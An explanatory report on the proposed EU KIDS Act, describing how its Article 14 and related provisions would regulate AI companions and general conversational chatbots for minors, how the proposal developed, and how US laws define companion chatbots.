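# AI companions in the proposed EU KIDS Act

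## What is the EU KIDS Act, and where do AI companions come into it?

The EU KIDS Act is a proposed EU law to protect people under 18 online. The European Commission, the EU's executive, put it forward on 17 September 2026 as document COM(2026) 681. The name is short for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". According to the Commission's introductory page, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the law is meant to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems and to replace diverging national rules with common EU ones.

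The proposal is not yet binding. Smalley (2026) noted in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that it becomes law only with the support of the European Parliament and the member states, whose governments sit in the Council of the EU. A separate bill in the US Congress is also called the KIDS Act.

Most of the early news coverage was about social media. *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, Dreyer's overview from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, notes that the public heard one number, 15, the age from which young people could open a social network or video-sharing account by themselves. That rule is a small part of a draft with more than 40 articles. The largest part concerns how online services are built, and it includes the rules on AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant. At the launch, Henna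 Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to play the part of "human friends" to minors, which would lower the risk of children becoming emotionally dependent on them, as Euractiv reported in *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

### How an EU regulation is built and how it becomes law

The Commission proposed the act as a regulation, which applies directly and in the same words in every member state. A directive, the other main kind of EU law, sets requirements that each state writes into its own law, usually with some room to vary them.

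The choice is a change for this field. Dreyer explains that member states were long responsible for protecting young people from harmful media, because this meant judging content, which was a matter of national cultural policy. The EU mostly set only minimum rules, through directives. The proposal deals almost entirely with design: default settings, recommender systems (the software that picks what a user sees next), notifications, and ways for strangers to make contact. Judging design doesn't require deciding which films or posts are fit for children, so the Commission could base the proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets the EU legislate for the internal market. That legal basis may also help explain why the duties on chatbots deal more with how a chatbot behaves towards a child over time than with particular things it may not say.

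A Commission proposal has three layers, and they differ in legal weight.

- The explanatory memorandum comes first. In it the Commission argues its case: why it wants the law, on what legal basis, and how the law fits with others. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on a Single Market For Digital Services* (2020), for example, opens with a memorandum on the reasons for that law and its objectives. The memorandum is no part of the law that eventually results.
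- The recitals follow. These are numbered paragraphs that give reasons and guide the reading of the law, but they impose no duty.
- The articles contain the rules themselves.

Article 14(1)(b) of the proposal would limit conversational memory, meaning a chatbot's use of what a minor told it in earlier conversations. Recital 32 gives the reason. As *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) summarises it, lasting memory lets a system gather sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. A regulator could use the recital to work out what the article covers, but the recital itself would impose no obligations on companies. Mentions in the memorandum create no obligations either, so not all of the roughly seventy mentions of AI companions that commentators counted in September would bind anyone.

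With the proposal, the Commission also published a communication on its general approach to online child safety and a staff paper analysing the likely impacts. Neither would have legal force.

The text next goes to the Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and to the Council. Each drafts its own changes, the two negotiate, and both must approve the same final wording. The 2020 proposal just mentioned became law as the Digital Services Act (DSA) through this process. The Commission proposed it on 15 December 2020. In September 2021 the member state then chairing the Council circulated a revised version of the opening chapters, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Chapters I and II, with respective recitals* (2021). The Parliament adopted its own amendments in January 2022, some of them to the recitals. After negotiations, the chair of the committee of national ambassadors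 sent a text to the Parliament's internal market committee with the Council of the EU's *Lettre à la présidente de la Commission IMCO du Parlement Européen* (2022). The law followed in October 2022, and its rule on protecting minors has applied to platforms generally since 2024.

The KIDS Act could move faster or slower than that, and its definitions and article numbers may well change. The European Commission described the Act as "adopted in September" in a notice of 2 October 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, but this means only that the commissioners approved the draft. In the same notice, the Commission invited comments until 26 November, which it would summarise and pass on to the Parliament and the Council. The text was still a draft when Marsh (2026) criticised it on 2 December in *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking*.

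### What an AI companion is

Companion chatbots come in quite different forms. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), published by the European consumer organisation BEUC, includes practical tests of three products that together cover most of the range.

Replika is an app built around a single character. The user chooses its name, appearance and role, such as friend or romantic partner, and keeps talking to that same character. Character.AI has a very large number of characters. Users pick one, often written by another user, or write their own, and conversations range from playful fiction to imagined love affairs. My AI is a chatbot inside Snapchat, the messaging and social media app. It appears in the list of users' chats with friends and also answers ordinary questions. A teenager has to seek out Replika, but a Snapchat user comes across My AI while doing something else,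 so the proposal has extra rules for embedded chatbots, those that a company offers inside another service.

People typically open an all-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini for a specific task, like a translation or a piece of homework, and leave when it is done. They use a companion for the conversation itself, and much of its appeal is that they can continue the next day with something that seems to know them.

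The underlying technology is much the same, though, and so are some of the uses. Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* distinguishes chatbots inside social and messaging platforms, general-purpose chatbots, and platforms made specifically for social interaction, and finds that people commonly seek company and emotional support in all three. *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, describes companionship as a growing everyday use of conversational AI among children, alongside information and schoolwork. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), hosted on the website of Virginia's Division of Legislative Services, goes further and concludes that for policy purposes there is little point in separating AI companions from chatbots that people happen to use for company, because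 the risks come from the language models and design features that both share.

The Commission's proposal defines AI companions separately from "general conversational chatbots", its category for all-purpose assistants. The legal definition of AI companions differs in places from the everyday meaning. Roeingh doubts that the separation matters much legally, since the same duties would apply to both.

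On a social network, young people meet other people through posts and messages, and the company's software arranges who sees what. This raises the familiar worries about contact from strangers, endless feeds, and the pull of likes and streaks. An AI companion involves no other person, and the provider's own system writes every reply, for one user, in private. Rules about contact lists and public profiles therefore barely apply, which leaves the system's own behaviour towards the child to regulate. Roeingh sees this as the main novelty of the proposal, a step from regulating what AI says to children towards also regulating how companies design it to interact with them.

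### What the proposal contains

The rules that matter most here are in three chapters, which *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes as follows.

Chapter II would regulate accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms. Children under 15 could not open their own accounts, though younger children could have some forms of supervised access. The chapter's age tiers do not cover AI companions.

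Chapter III contains the duties of safety by design, that is, duties on how a provider builds a service and sets its defaults, as opposed to duties to take down particular content. It covers six kinds of service:

- online social networking services, such as Instagram
- video-sharing platform services, such as YouTube
- online games
- AI companions
- general conversational chatbots
- software application stores, where users download apps

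Dreyer gets seven by counting gaming platforms separately from games, and adds that a few provisions concern companies that run operating systems. The two chatbot categories are new, but most of the other definitions come from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the market power of the largest technology companies. The rules would apply to services that people in the EU can use, wherever the provider is based. Non-profit encyclopedias, educational and scientific repositories, open-source platforms and public authorities' services are exempt. Messaging services are also not covered, because they do not count as social networks under the borrowed definition. Dreyer finds this remarkable because so much of the risk of unwanted contact arises in messengers.

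Chapter III includes rules on addictive design, recommender systems, safe settings, contact between users, spending, and tools for minors and their guardians. Some articles apply only to certain services. Article 9 would prohibit providers of social media and video-sharing platforms from designing or running them in ways likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. It lists autoplay, feeds without meaningful breaks, and notifications that pull a minor back to the service. Article 14, the counterpart for chatbots, would require providers of AI companions and general conversational chatbots to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency.

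*How the EU Kids Act Can Promote Interoperability for Online Safety* (Sheikh, 2026) highlights Section 6 of the draft, which would let guardians limit screen time, manage account settings and receive warnings about possible risks. On very large online platforms, a legal category for services with at least 45 million users in the EU, guardians could also do this with tools from other companies.

Galissaire points out that the Chapter III duties would apply by default, and that a provider could lift them only for users it has established to be adults. An adult who has not shown their age would therefore get the version of a companion app made for minors. This would give a company that wants to keep offering adults simulated romance a strong reason to check ages, even though Chapter II sets no minimum age for its product.

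Chapter V sets the rules for age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The strictest kind is age verification, which relies on proof such as an identity document. Age estimation is less strict and infers age from signs, as when software judges it from a photograph of a face. The chapter specifies when a provider must use verification and when a less strict method is enough.

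### The two laws it would build on

Of the EU laws that already affect children's use of these services, two matter most for AI companions. The DSA governs online intermediaries, platforms and search engines. Its Article 28 requires platforms open to minors, except those run by micro and small firms, to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on how to comply. Galissaire reads Chapter III of the KIDS Act as partly turning that advice into binding rules, with games and chatbots added.

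The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, sets stricter duties for riskier AI systems and bans certain manipulative or exploitative practices. In Roeingh's view, its drafters did not have people forming relationships with chatbots in mind, and EU law has so far dealt with AI companions mostly indirectly.

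## How often does the text mention AI companions, and what does the count show?

The figure of about seventy mentions has no traceable source. It is unknown who made the count, how they made it or which document they used, and no breakdown is available. The figure may be roughly right, but because it is unverified, any argument that AI companions are a significant part of the proposal has to rest on specific provisions.

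A count made in September could be based on either the draft or the published text, because the draft was circulating before the Commission published its proposal. On 15 September, two days before the launch, Euronews's *Leak* (2026) described the plan from a document the outlet had obtained. The same week, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, cautioned that the draft could still change. Its headline described a ban on chatbots for under-15s, which is not what the Commission proposed.

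### What a word count picks up

Searching the published file for "AI companion" would find both the singular and the plural, including in headings and footnotes. The total would combine mentions in the explanatory memorandum, the recitals and the binding articles. Separate counts for each would be far more useful.

Legal drafting tends to raise such totals. Drafters often repeat a defined term where ordinary prose would use "it" or "these services", because a pronoun can leave room for argument. AI companions are also one of the six kinds of service in Chapter III, along with software application stores. Each provision that lists all six adds a mention of AI companions, even if it contains no rule written specifically for them.

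Cross-references can make the count too low, because a search would miss duties that bind companion providers without naming them. For example, an article can impose a duty on "the providers referred to in" an earlier article.

Counting the passages that name all the covered services would show how much of the total comes from the stock list of those services. One would then set these passages aside, and do the same with passages that name AI companions together with general conversational chatbots, because those rules apply to conversational AI as a whole. Only the remaining passages could show how much of the proposal concerns companions alone.

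A comparison with social media needs similar care. The legal term is "online social networking service", but a memorandum or recital may well use "social media" or "platforms" for much the same thing. Counting only the legal term would understate social media's prominence, while counting every use of "platforms" would include video-sharing and gaming services.

If the high count is even approximately right, AI companions are a category the text actively uses, not just a passing example in a recital. The count doesn't show how strict the rules are or whether they treat companions differently from other chatbots.

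### Where AI companions carry legal weight

The provisions that Galissaire and Roeingh cite by number give a better picture. The table shows which services each one covers.

| Provision | Subject | Social networks and video-sharing | AI companions | General conversational chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter II | Age limits for accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Chapter III, list of services | Safety by design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
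| Article 9 | Compulsive use | Yes | No | No |
| Article 14 | Simulated relationships, conversational memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Article 34(1) | Supervision through the DSA's system | Yes | No | No |
| Article 34(2) | Supervision through the AI Act's system | No | Yes | Yes |

Article 14 is the main provision written for conversational AI. A single mention of AI companions in Article 34(2) places their providers under a different supervisory system from social networks.

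A count of mentions misses some of the most important differences in how the proposed Act treats AI companions, because those differences come from provisions that leave companions out. The age limits in Chapter II are one example. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) highlights the contrast between a clear minimum age for social media and a "notably different" approach to chatbots and companions.

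The table therefore supports the September commentary on one point, that the proposal treats AI companions separately from social media, with their own design duties and supervisors. It gives much less support to the idea that companions form a category of their own, since general conversational chatbots have the same entry as companions in every row. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the decision to put both kinds of chatbot into a single child protection framework.

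For the same reason, counting only "AI companion" could understate how much of the text concerns companionship, which children also seek from general-purpose chatbots. Galissaire reports a June 2026 YouGov survey of French 11- to 17-year-olds that covered both these chatbots and companion apps. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in these tools. When a child confides in a general-purpose chatbot, the rules for general conversational chatbots may be the ones that matter.

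The number of mentions also doesn't show how new the proposal is. In May 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) wrote that the EU had no specific legal framework focused on AI companions. One binding article addressed to their providers is therefore a larger change than any number of mentions in a memorandum.

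## How did AI companions get into the proposal, and where does it stand?

The European Parliament asked for a minimum age for AI companions almost a year before the Commission proposed the KIDS Act. The Commission included companions in its proposal, but without the minimum age.

### What Parliament asked for in 2025

On 16 October 2025 the Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee approved a report calling for an EU-wide age limit of 16 for using social media and AI companions without parental consent. The Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the liberal Renew group and the Greens backed the report, according to MLex's *EU Parliament wants EU-wide age limit of 16 for social media* (2025). The Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose was its rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting it and steering it through Parliament.

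The full Parliament followed on 26 November with a resolution, *Protection of minors online* (2025). Parliament's summary gives the vote as 483 to 82, with 86 abstentions, though some sources give 92 against. Such resolutions are not binding. Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so it uses them to press the Commission to do so.

Paragraph 28 proposes that children under 16 need a parent's permission to use social media, video-sharing platforms and "AI companions that present risks to minors". Children under 13 could not use social media even with permission. Parliament did not extend this ban to companions or video-sharing platforms. It asked a panel of experts, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was setting up, to look into doing so. Even at this stage, members were a little less sure about barring children from companions than from social networks, though they wanted strict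 age checks for both.

In paragraph 77, members also asked the Commission to consider extra safeguards, transparency standards and "a prohibition of human-like features" for chatbots as part of its review of consumer law. They said chatbots should not nudge children into buying things and children should be able to easily stop interacting with them. Another paragraph lists companionship chatbots among the AI tools that can harm mental health, and links such harm to suicides.

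The September 2026 proposal is much closer to paragraph 77 than to paragraph 28, though the emphasis has moved from purchases to emotional dependency.

### The Commission's position before the proposal

Early in 2026, dozens of members of the Parliament called on the Commission to consider restricting companion-type services, according to Spotmedia's *AI chatbots are not our friends*. The article also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lead author of a scientific report on AI, as saying that "even ordinary chatbots can become companions". A rule limited to dedicated companion apps would not cover ordinary chatbots used this way.

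The Commission replied to the resolution in writing in the first half of 2026, but gave little hint of what it would later propose. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 26 November 2025* does not use the term "AI companion". The Commission wrote about chatbots mainly as parts of other services, which could fall under the DSA if the service around them did. Its example was Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. It had asked X about Grok's risks and in January 2026 had opened a formal investigation, in particular over manipulated sexual images. Replika, which is not part of a social network, does not fit that pattern. For chatbots in general, the Commission pointed to the AI Act's transparency rules, due to apply from August 2026.

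Each heading in the reply lists the paragraphs of the resolution that it answers, and none lists paragraph 28 or 77. The Commission took no position on an age limit of 16. It referred to the expert panel, which was to advise on how best to protect children online. On addictive design, it pointed to the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law it planned to propose at the end of 2026.

Von der Leyen's speech in Copenhagen on 12 May had much the same focus. Landauro and Foo (2026) report in *EU plans new rules targeting addictive design on TikTok, Meta* that she blamed business models that treat children's attention as a commodity, and said the Commission might propose a minimum age for platforms that summer. She also called for strict limits on AI in social media, but their report does not mention companions. Creatives Unite's *EU Prepares Summer Law to Bar Children from Social Media* adds that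 she called the minimum age a "social media delay" and said a proposal would depend on the panel's findings.

Parliament's research service, by contrast, devoted a briefing to companions that month. In *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) define companions as chatbots powered by large language models and designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interactions. They accept that some problems are common to all chatbots, but argue that companions raise further ones because users can customise them and grow strongly attached to them. They cite reports of companions drawing children into sexualised conversations or prompting them to harm themselves, and they call for safeguards specifically for children.

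By August, observers expected the proposal to affect chatbot companies. In *Platforms set to see EU’s full child-safety rulebook take shape by year-end*, Brandstätter (2026) wrote that it would probably cover minimum ages and safety by design, and that child protection had become a legal problem for "emerging AI-chatbot providers" as well as for social media and games companies.

It is harder to establish why the Commission included companions. In its October call for feedback, it listed the evidence behind the proposal: a report by the co-chairs of the expert panel, consultations with children, parents and educators, and a 2026 study of children's experiences online. It did not tie any of these to companions in particular. The choice of legal form may also have mattered, because rules on an app in which the user meets no other people would have fit awkwardly in a revised DSA. Galissaire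 notes that it was unclear until the very end whether the Commission would revise its existing laws or write a new one.

### The leaked draft and the published text

Reuters reported on the draft on 14 September, three days before the launch, and TechSpot repeated the story the next day. According to that report, the limits for under-15s covered chatbots and online games as well as social media and video-sharing, with exceptions for supervised use. The published proposal applies them only to accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* also describes the age tiers as rules on social media.

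The table compares TechSpot's account of the draft with what Euractiv, Galissaire and LaCasse wrote about the proposal after its launch.

| | Draft as reported on 15 September | Proposal of 17 September |
|---|---|---|
| Services with limits for under-15s | Social media, video-sharing, chatbots, online games | Social media, video-sharing |
| Ages 13 and 14 | Introductory social media and video accounts set up by parents, with restricted contacts and strict time limits | "Mini-accounts" set up by a parent or guardian, with fewer social functions and at most an hour's use a day |
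| Under 13 | Child-friendly services through accounts that parents fully control; nothing for under-3s | No creating social media accounts |
| Age checks | For opening social media and video accounts, and before children download online games | Verification for new social media and video accounts, estimation for existing ones; age assurance for AI assistants, chatbots and online games |

None of these sources explains why chatbots dropped out of the first row. The Commission may have narrowed the limits in the last few days, or the early reports may have confused the services the law would cover with those that would have an age limit. TechSpot's details make a misreading look somewhat likelier than a late change of policy. The accounts it describes for 13- and 14-year-olds are social media and video accounts, much like those in the published proposal. It gives no rule for a 14-year-old's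 access to chatbots, though one would expect such a rule if chatbots had an age limit with exceptions. Only the draft articles could settle the question.

### What the Commission said at the launch

Von der Leyen previewed the act in her State of the Union speech on 16 September and presented it with Virkkunen the next day. Virkkunen said the aim was that chatbots and AI assistants should no longer play the part of "human friends" to minors. Article 14 is narrower, because its rule on simulated relationships covers only those likely to create emotional dependency. Under that rule, a chatbot could still be friendly to a child, and perhaps even play a friend in a story, if dependency was unlikely to follow.

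Von der Leyen talked mostly about platforms. Euractiv reports that she said parents cannot compete with algorithms and should not have to. Asked whether age checks might weaken standards for content, she said an age limit would not release technology companies from responsibility for what is on their platforms, and that they would have to prove their services were designed to be safe for under-18s. There is no age limit for companions, so protecting children who use them would depend on the design rules.

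At a technical briefing after the press conference, a senior EU official said that AI assistants, chatbots and online games would have to use age assurance, and that providers could infer a user's age from behaviour or bank card information. So a companion app would have to work out which of its users were children, but would not have to turn them away.

### Governments' positions

Ministers discussed the proposal in public in Brussels on 20 November. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act*, reports that nearly all of them welcomed its aims and that there was broad support for safety by design, the part that covers companions. She sorts the debate under seven headings, and none of them is about chatbots. The arguments were over social media accounts:

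- **Whether to have an age limit.** Most governments want one. Estonia is against: its culture minister, Heidy Purga, said that children would get round a ban, that bans create a false sense of security, and that some children find support and understanding only online. Finland was still working out its position, and six other countries, Lithuania among them, did not say whether they supported a minimum age.
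- **Which age.** Germany wants 13. Poland, Denmark and Slovenia favour 15. Spain and Sweden want member states to be free to set a higher age than the EU's, while the Commission wants the same age everywhere.
- **Mini-accounts.** Germany praised the graduated approach. Austria feared that it would shift responsibility from platforms to parents, and the Netherlands pointed out that not every child has the same parental support.
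- **Proof of parental responsibility.** An adult opening a mini-account would have to show digitally that they are the child's legal guardian. Germany is among the countries with doubts about this.

Luxembourg called the mini-accounts complex and impractical. Its media minister, Elisabeth Margue, still urged swift adoption of the law as a whole and welcomed that service providers would bear the main responsibility, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Calls For Coherent Regulatory Framework as Part of EU Kids Act* (2026).

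Estonia's last point applies to companions as well, since some children confide in a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. The point has already come up in the Council's drafting. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of December, has circulated a first set of changes. Meineck (2026) published them on 4 December in *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen*. The most striking change would require social media and video platforms to shut out, for at least eight hours a night, anyone who has not proved they are an adult.

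Article 14 of the Commission's proposal would stop chatbot providers from using a minor's earlier conversations in later ones by default, unless the minor's safety requires it. Ireland has added a recital, 32b, that spells out this exception. Under the recital, providers should keep and use sensitive information that points to a serious risk, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or psychosis, and should send "early warnings" to the child's guardians.

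Meineck sees a contradiction in requiring providers to respect young people's privacy while scanning their confidential conversations for signs of a crisis. The warnings could also make matters worse for children who face violence or rejection from their parents, and who would have to fear that the chatbot would report to them. However, the passage is a recital, so it would not itself oblige a company to alert anyone. The Council would have to write a duty to warn parents into an article to make it binding.

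Ireland has so far largely left the most disputed questions alone. Meineck lists five: the age limit, the range of services covered, the methods of age checking, the mini-accounts and the proof of parental responsibility. The Commission's draft uses broad definitions with no exceptions for small providers, so narrowing the range of services covered might exempt some companion apps. Changes to the age checks would affect how companion apps tell children from adults.

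### Parliament's negotiators and the timetable

In Parliament, the political groups concerned have agreed on two rapporteurs, one from S&D and one from the EPP. Urfi (2026), in *Tiszás képviselő lehet az online gyerekvédelem uniós jelentéstevője*, reported on 17 November that the EPP has chosen Dóra Dávid, a Hungarian member from the Tisza party. Dávid was the EPP's "shadow rapporteur" for Parliament's earlier report on protecting minors online, which means she followed the text for a group that was not leading on it. She supports a common age limit but says it is no cure-all, and she wants rules that authorities can enforce and that keep up with technology.

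The culture and education committee will give an opinion, so another committee leads. The internal market committee is the obvious candidate, since it produced the 2025 resolution and handled the DSA. The EPP has chosen Sunčana Glavak of Croatia to work on the culture committee's opinion. In her announcement, carried in HRT's *Sunčana Glavak izvjestiteljica EPP-a za mišljenje o EU Kids Actu* (2026), she promised to push for privacy by default, age-appropriate design and limits on manipulative and addictive features. Parliament has yet to decide whether to revive its 2025 demand for an age limit on companions.

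The Commission's feedback period closed on 26 November, and in early December Parliament and the Council were still working on their positions. Lithuania takes over as chair of the Council in January. The DSA took 22 months from proposal to law. At that pace, the KIDS Act would become law in July 2028, and companies would have to comply some time after that.

Several governments may not want to wait that long. To avoid overlaps with the KIDS Act, the Commission has been putting national age-limit laws on hold for 12 months. Austria's cannot start before July 2027, a delay its government says it "very much regrets". Greece plans to bring its law into force in January 2027, Germany is still working on one, and the Commission is due to make a second decision on France's in mid-December. Denmark wants to be able to apply its own minimum age until the EU law takes effect. These disputes are about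 social media, but the rules on companions are in the same regulation and cannot take effect until governments and Parliament have settled the disputes.

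## What counts as an AI companion?

The proposal's duties for chatbots apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots, so a company first has to work out whether it offers either of them. The term "AI companion" has no settled legal meaning, and psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction discuss AI companions far more than lawyers do. The Digital Markets Act, from which the Commission borrowed most of its other definitions, defines a "virtual assistant" by the tasks it carries out and the services it gives access to, which doesn't help identify an AI companion. The Commission therefore wrote two new definitions.

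### The two definitions

Dreyer and Roeingh describe the new definitions but do not quote them. Their accounts make some elements fairly clear and leave an important one open.

AI companions and general conversational chatbots are both AI systems that people converse with, so a tool that only makes pictures or filters spam would be neither. The word "general" suggests that a general conversational chatbot has to be able to discuss almost any subject. An AI companion could presumably be a single character that discusses only a few.

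Roeingh writes that the definitions can cover all-purpose chatbots as well as dedicated companions, depending on which terms a product meets. On that reading, an assistant sold for work and study could legally count as an AI companion.

The duties in Article 14 apply only to systems that minors can access, but a product can be an AI companion whether or not minors can access it. An app that admitted only people who had proved they were adults would still be an AI companion, though the duties would not apply to it.

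The duties also cover emotional dependency. Roeingh stresses that Article 14 targets the design choices that turn companionship into dependency, not companionship itself. A company could therefore offer an AI companion to a 15-year-old and fully comply with the law.

The test for whether a chatbot counts as a companion is still open. It could be based on what the provider built the system for, what the system can do, or how it behaves in conversation. EU practice suggests a test based on the provider's purpose. The American law firm ZwillGen notes that the AI Act applies according to a system's intended purpose, and the European Parliamentary Research Service also defined companions by what they are designed for. A purpose test would be consistent with related laws, but it would give providers some control over their own classification, because they write the product descriptions. A capability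 test would remove that control and cover many more products.

### Five products

The proposed Act clearly covers romantic companion apps but not ordinary customer-service bots. It certainly covers all-purpose assistants too, though their category is uncertain. Chatbots inside messaging apps and talking characters in games are harder to classify.

A romantic companion app meets all three tests. Its provider built it to simulate a relationship, it can do so, and it does so in every conversation. Calling the app entertainment in the terms of service would not change much, since its design would still show its purpose. The app would be just as much a companion if its character were set to "friend" or "mentor" instead of a romantic partner.

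An online shop's customer-service bot answers questions about deliveries and returns. It seems to fall outside the proposal only because of the definitions, since it is not general and nobody designed it to keep customers company. None of the proposal's express exemptions covers shops, though one covers public authorities' services, such as a town hall's chatbot. This could matter for a shop whose bot is a large language model with little added beyond branding. If the bot will also discuss a customer's exams or break-up, it starts to look like a general conversational chatbot. The shop can avoid the problem by restricting what the bot will talk about.

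The all-purpose assistant is the case that affects most children. Suppose a 14-year-old uses one for maths in the afternoon and tells it at night that she has no friends. A test based on the product's purpose would classify it as a general conversational chatbot. A test based on its capabilities might also classify it as an AI companion, particularly if it remembers earlier conversations or lets users give it a personality. A test based on each person's actual use would make it a companion for this girl but not for a child who uses it only for maths, and no provider could apply that test before putting a product on the market. The provider's duties under Article 14 are the same whether or not the assistant counts as a companion.

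Snapchat's My AI, a chatbot embedded in a messaging app, could belong to either category, and Article 14 should apply to it either way. The proposal also restricts how other services present such chatbots, and Roeingh lists social networks, video-sharing platforms and games as the hosts covered by that rule. Messaging services do not count as social networks, so the same chatbot might fall under the rule in one app but not in another.

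Snapchat itself is hard to classify. The Digital Markets Act's definition of a social network covers platforms where people connect, share content and discover other users and content. Snapchat has public videos and recommendations, so it fits this definition much better than a plain messenger does. An app used only for private chats and calls probably falls outside it, even if a chatbot appears at the top of the contact list.

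The talking character in a game is the least certain of the five. A blacksmith with only fixed lines is not a conversational AI system in any useful sense. If a language model writes the blacksmith's replies but they only discuss swords and quests, the character is neither general nor much of a companion. A character that befriends the player, remembers what the player said about their parents and asks about them the next day is close to Replika in a game world. Many games will fall between these last two examples. Fiction alone cannot separate game characters from companions, because much of what users do on Character.AI is also fiction.

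Lawyers have raised the same worry about an American bill, the CHAT Act, which defines companion chatbots by their primary purpose. In *Leveling Up Regulation*, Frei, Kartheuser and Sparzynski warn that an overly broad law could misclassify fairly harmless entertainment as emotional companions and burden developers with compliance costs. Misclassification would have milder consequences in the EU because Chapter III already imposes duties on online games. Players would still have those protections if the character fell outside the chatbot rules, and if it fell inside them, the rules would add to duties the developer already had.

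### Would a single category do?

In October 2026, Roeingh objected that the two categories have "little legal significance". He argued that the same duties apply to both and that their boundaries are hard to predict.

He is right that the duties would be the same for both categories. The supervisors would be the same too, so moving a product from one category to the other would change nothing for its provider. But this makes his complaint about the blurred boundary between them much weaker. The boundary that costs companies money is the one between chatbots that the proposal covers and those that it does not, and merging the categories would not move it.

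Merging them would also require a new definition. A single-character romance app is not a general chatbot, and few people would call a homework assistant a companion. The Commission would need a broader term, such as "conversational AI", and would then have to exclude shop bots and game characters. American legislators have also tried to define these systems. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) classifies their bills and was published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. It found that the broadest definitions cover anything that simulates conversation, which may include old customer-service tools that follow a decision tree. Narrower definitions require a system to accept open-ended input and produce replies that nobody wrote in advance. A Utah bill, HB 286, instead covers chatbots with human-like responses, likely use by minors and at least a million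 monthly users, which would exclude small companion apps.

Colorado's 2026 chatbot law shows that a merged category can work for at least some duties. It requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, whether or not the service is a companion (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

The main drawback of merging the categories is that it would be harder to treat companions differently later. If the Parliament's negotiators revive its 2025 demand for an age limit on companions, they can attach it to a category already in the text. With a merged category, they would have to define companions during the negotiations or apply the limit to every homework assistant too. But if an age limit applied only to companions, the boundary between the categories would determine which products a 14-year-old could open, and Roeingh's complaint would become serious.

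Regulators should probably expect more of an app that sells a relationship than of an assistant that is sometimes friendly, but they could do so under a single category. Article 14 already includes a test of whether particular features are likely to create dependency, and the provider of an app built around affection would have to justify more such features.

Dropping general chatbots and regulating only companions would be a much bigger mistake. The British government came close to this in June 2026, when it announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s alongside its ban on social media for under-16s. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) argues that this misjudges what teenagers do. It reports that most have used an AI companion, but that they overwhelmingly turn to ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant, not a romantic partner. If that is right, a rule about romance would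 miss most of the conversations that worry people.

The French survey Galissaire cites supports his position on general-purpose tools. YouGov questioned 970 children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Many parents do not know how often their children use general chatbots, which is an argument against leaving these tools to parents. The survey is weaker evidence on emotional reliance, because children who said they confide in AI tools may have done no more than complain about a teacher once.

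A companion-only rule would also be easy to avoid. Roeingh observes that steady empathy, agreement and human-like replies can be enough to make a bot feel like a friend, even if it does not call itself one. Under a purpose test, a provider could advertise its product as an assistant instead of a companion while keeping the warm replies and the memory. With both categories in the law, the provider gains nothing by changing the label.

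The Future of Life Institute has asked for clearly defined protections. Its five recommendations concern Article 14 and the provisions that determine its scope.

### How American laws draw the line

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills introduced in US states this year. Gluck and Fryc sort the definitions of companion chatbots into three models, based on the system's capability, its behaviour, or its developer's intent. Most of the bills also list exclusions. Lawmakers in the same state often choose different models. Florida had some bills based on capability and others on intent, Washington some on capability and others on behaviour, and Virginia some on behaviour and others on intent.

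| Model | Leading example | What makes a chatbot a companion | Usual exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | California's SB 243 | It is able to simulate social or relational interaction, however the company markets it | Customer-service bots, video game bots, stand-alone voice assistants |
| Behaviour | New York's S-3008C | It retains information from earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions and sustains dialogue on personal topics | Customer service, efficiency and research tools, internal business use |
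| Intent | The federal GUARD Act | Its developer designed or marketed it to simulate interpersonal or emotional relationships | In most bills, systems limited to replies on narrow topics |

California enacted SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its definition has several parts:

- The product is "an artificial intelligence system with a natural language interface". This covers nearly every modern chatbot.
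- It gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs", which a fixed script or a menu does not.
- It is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The system need not have been built for that, and a particular user need not rely on it.
- The ways of meeting those needs include "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

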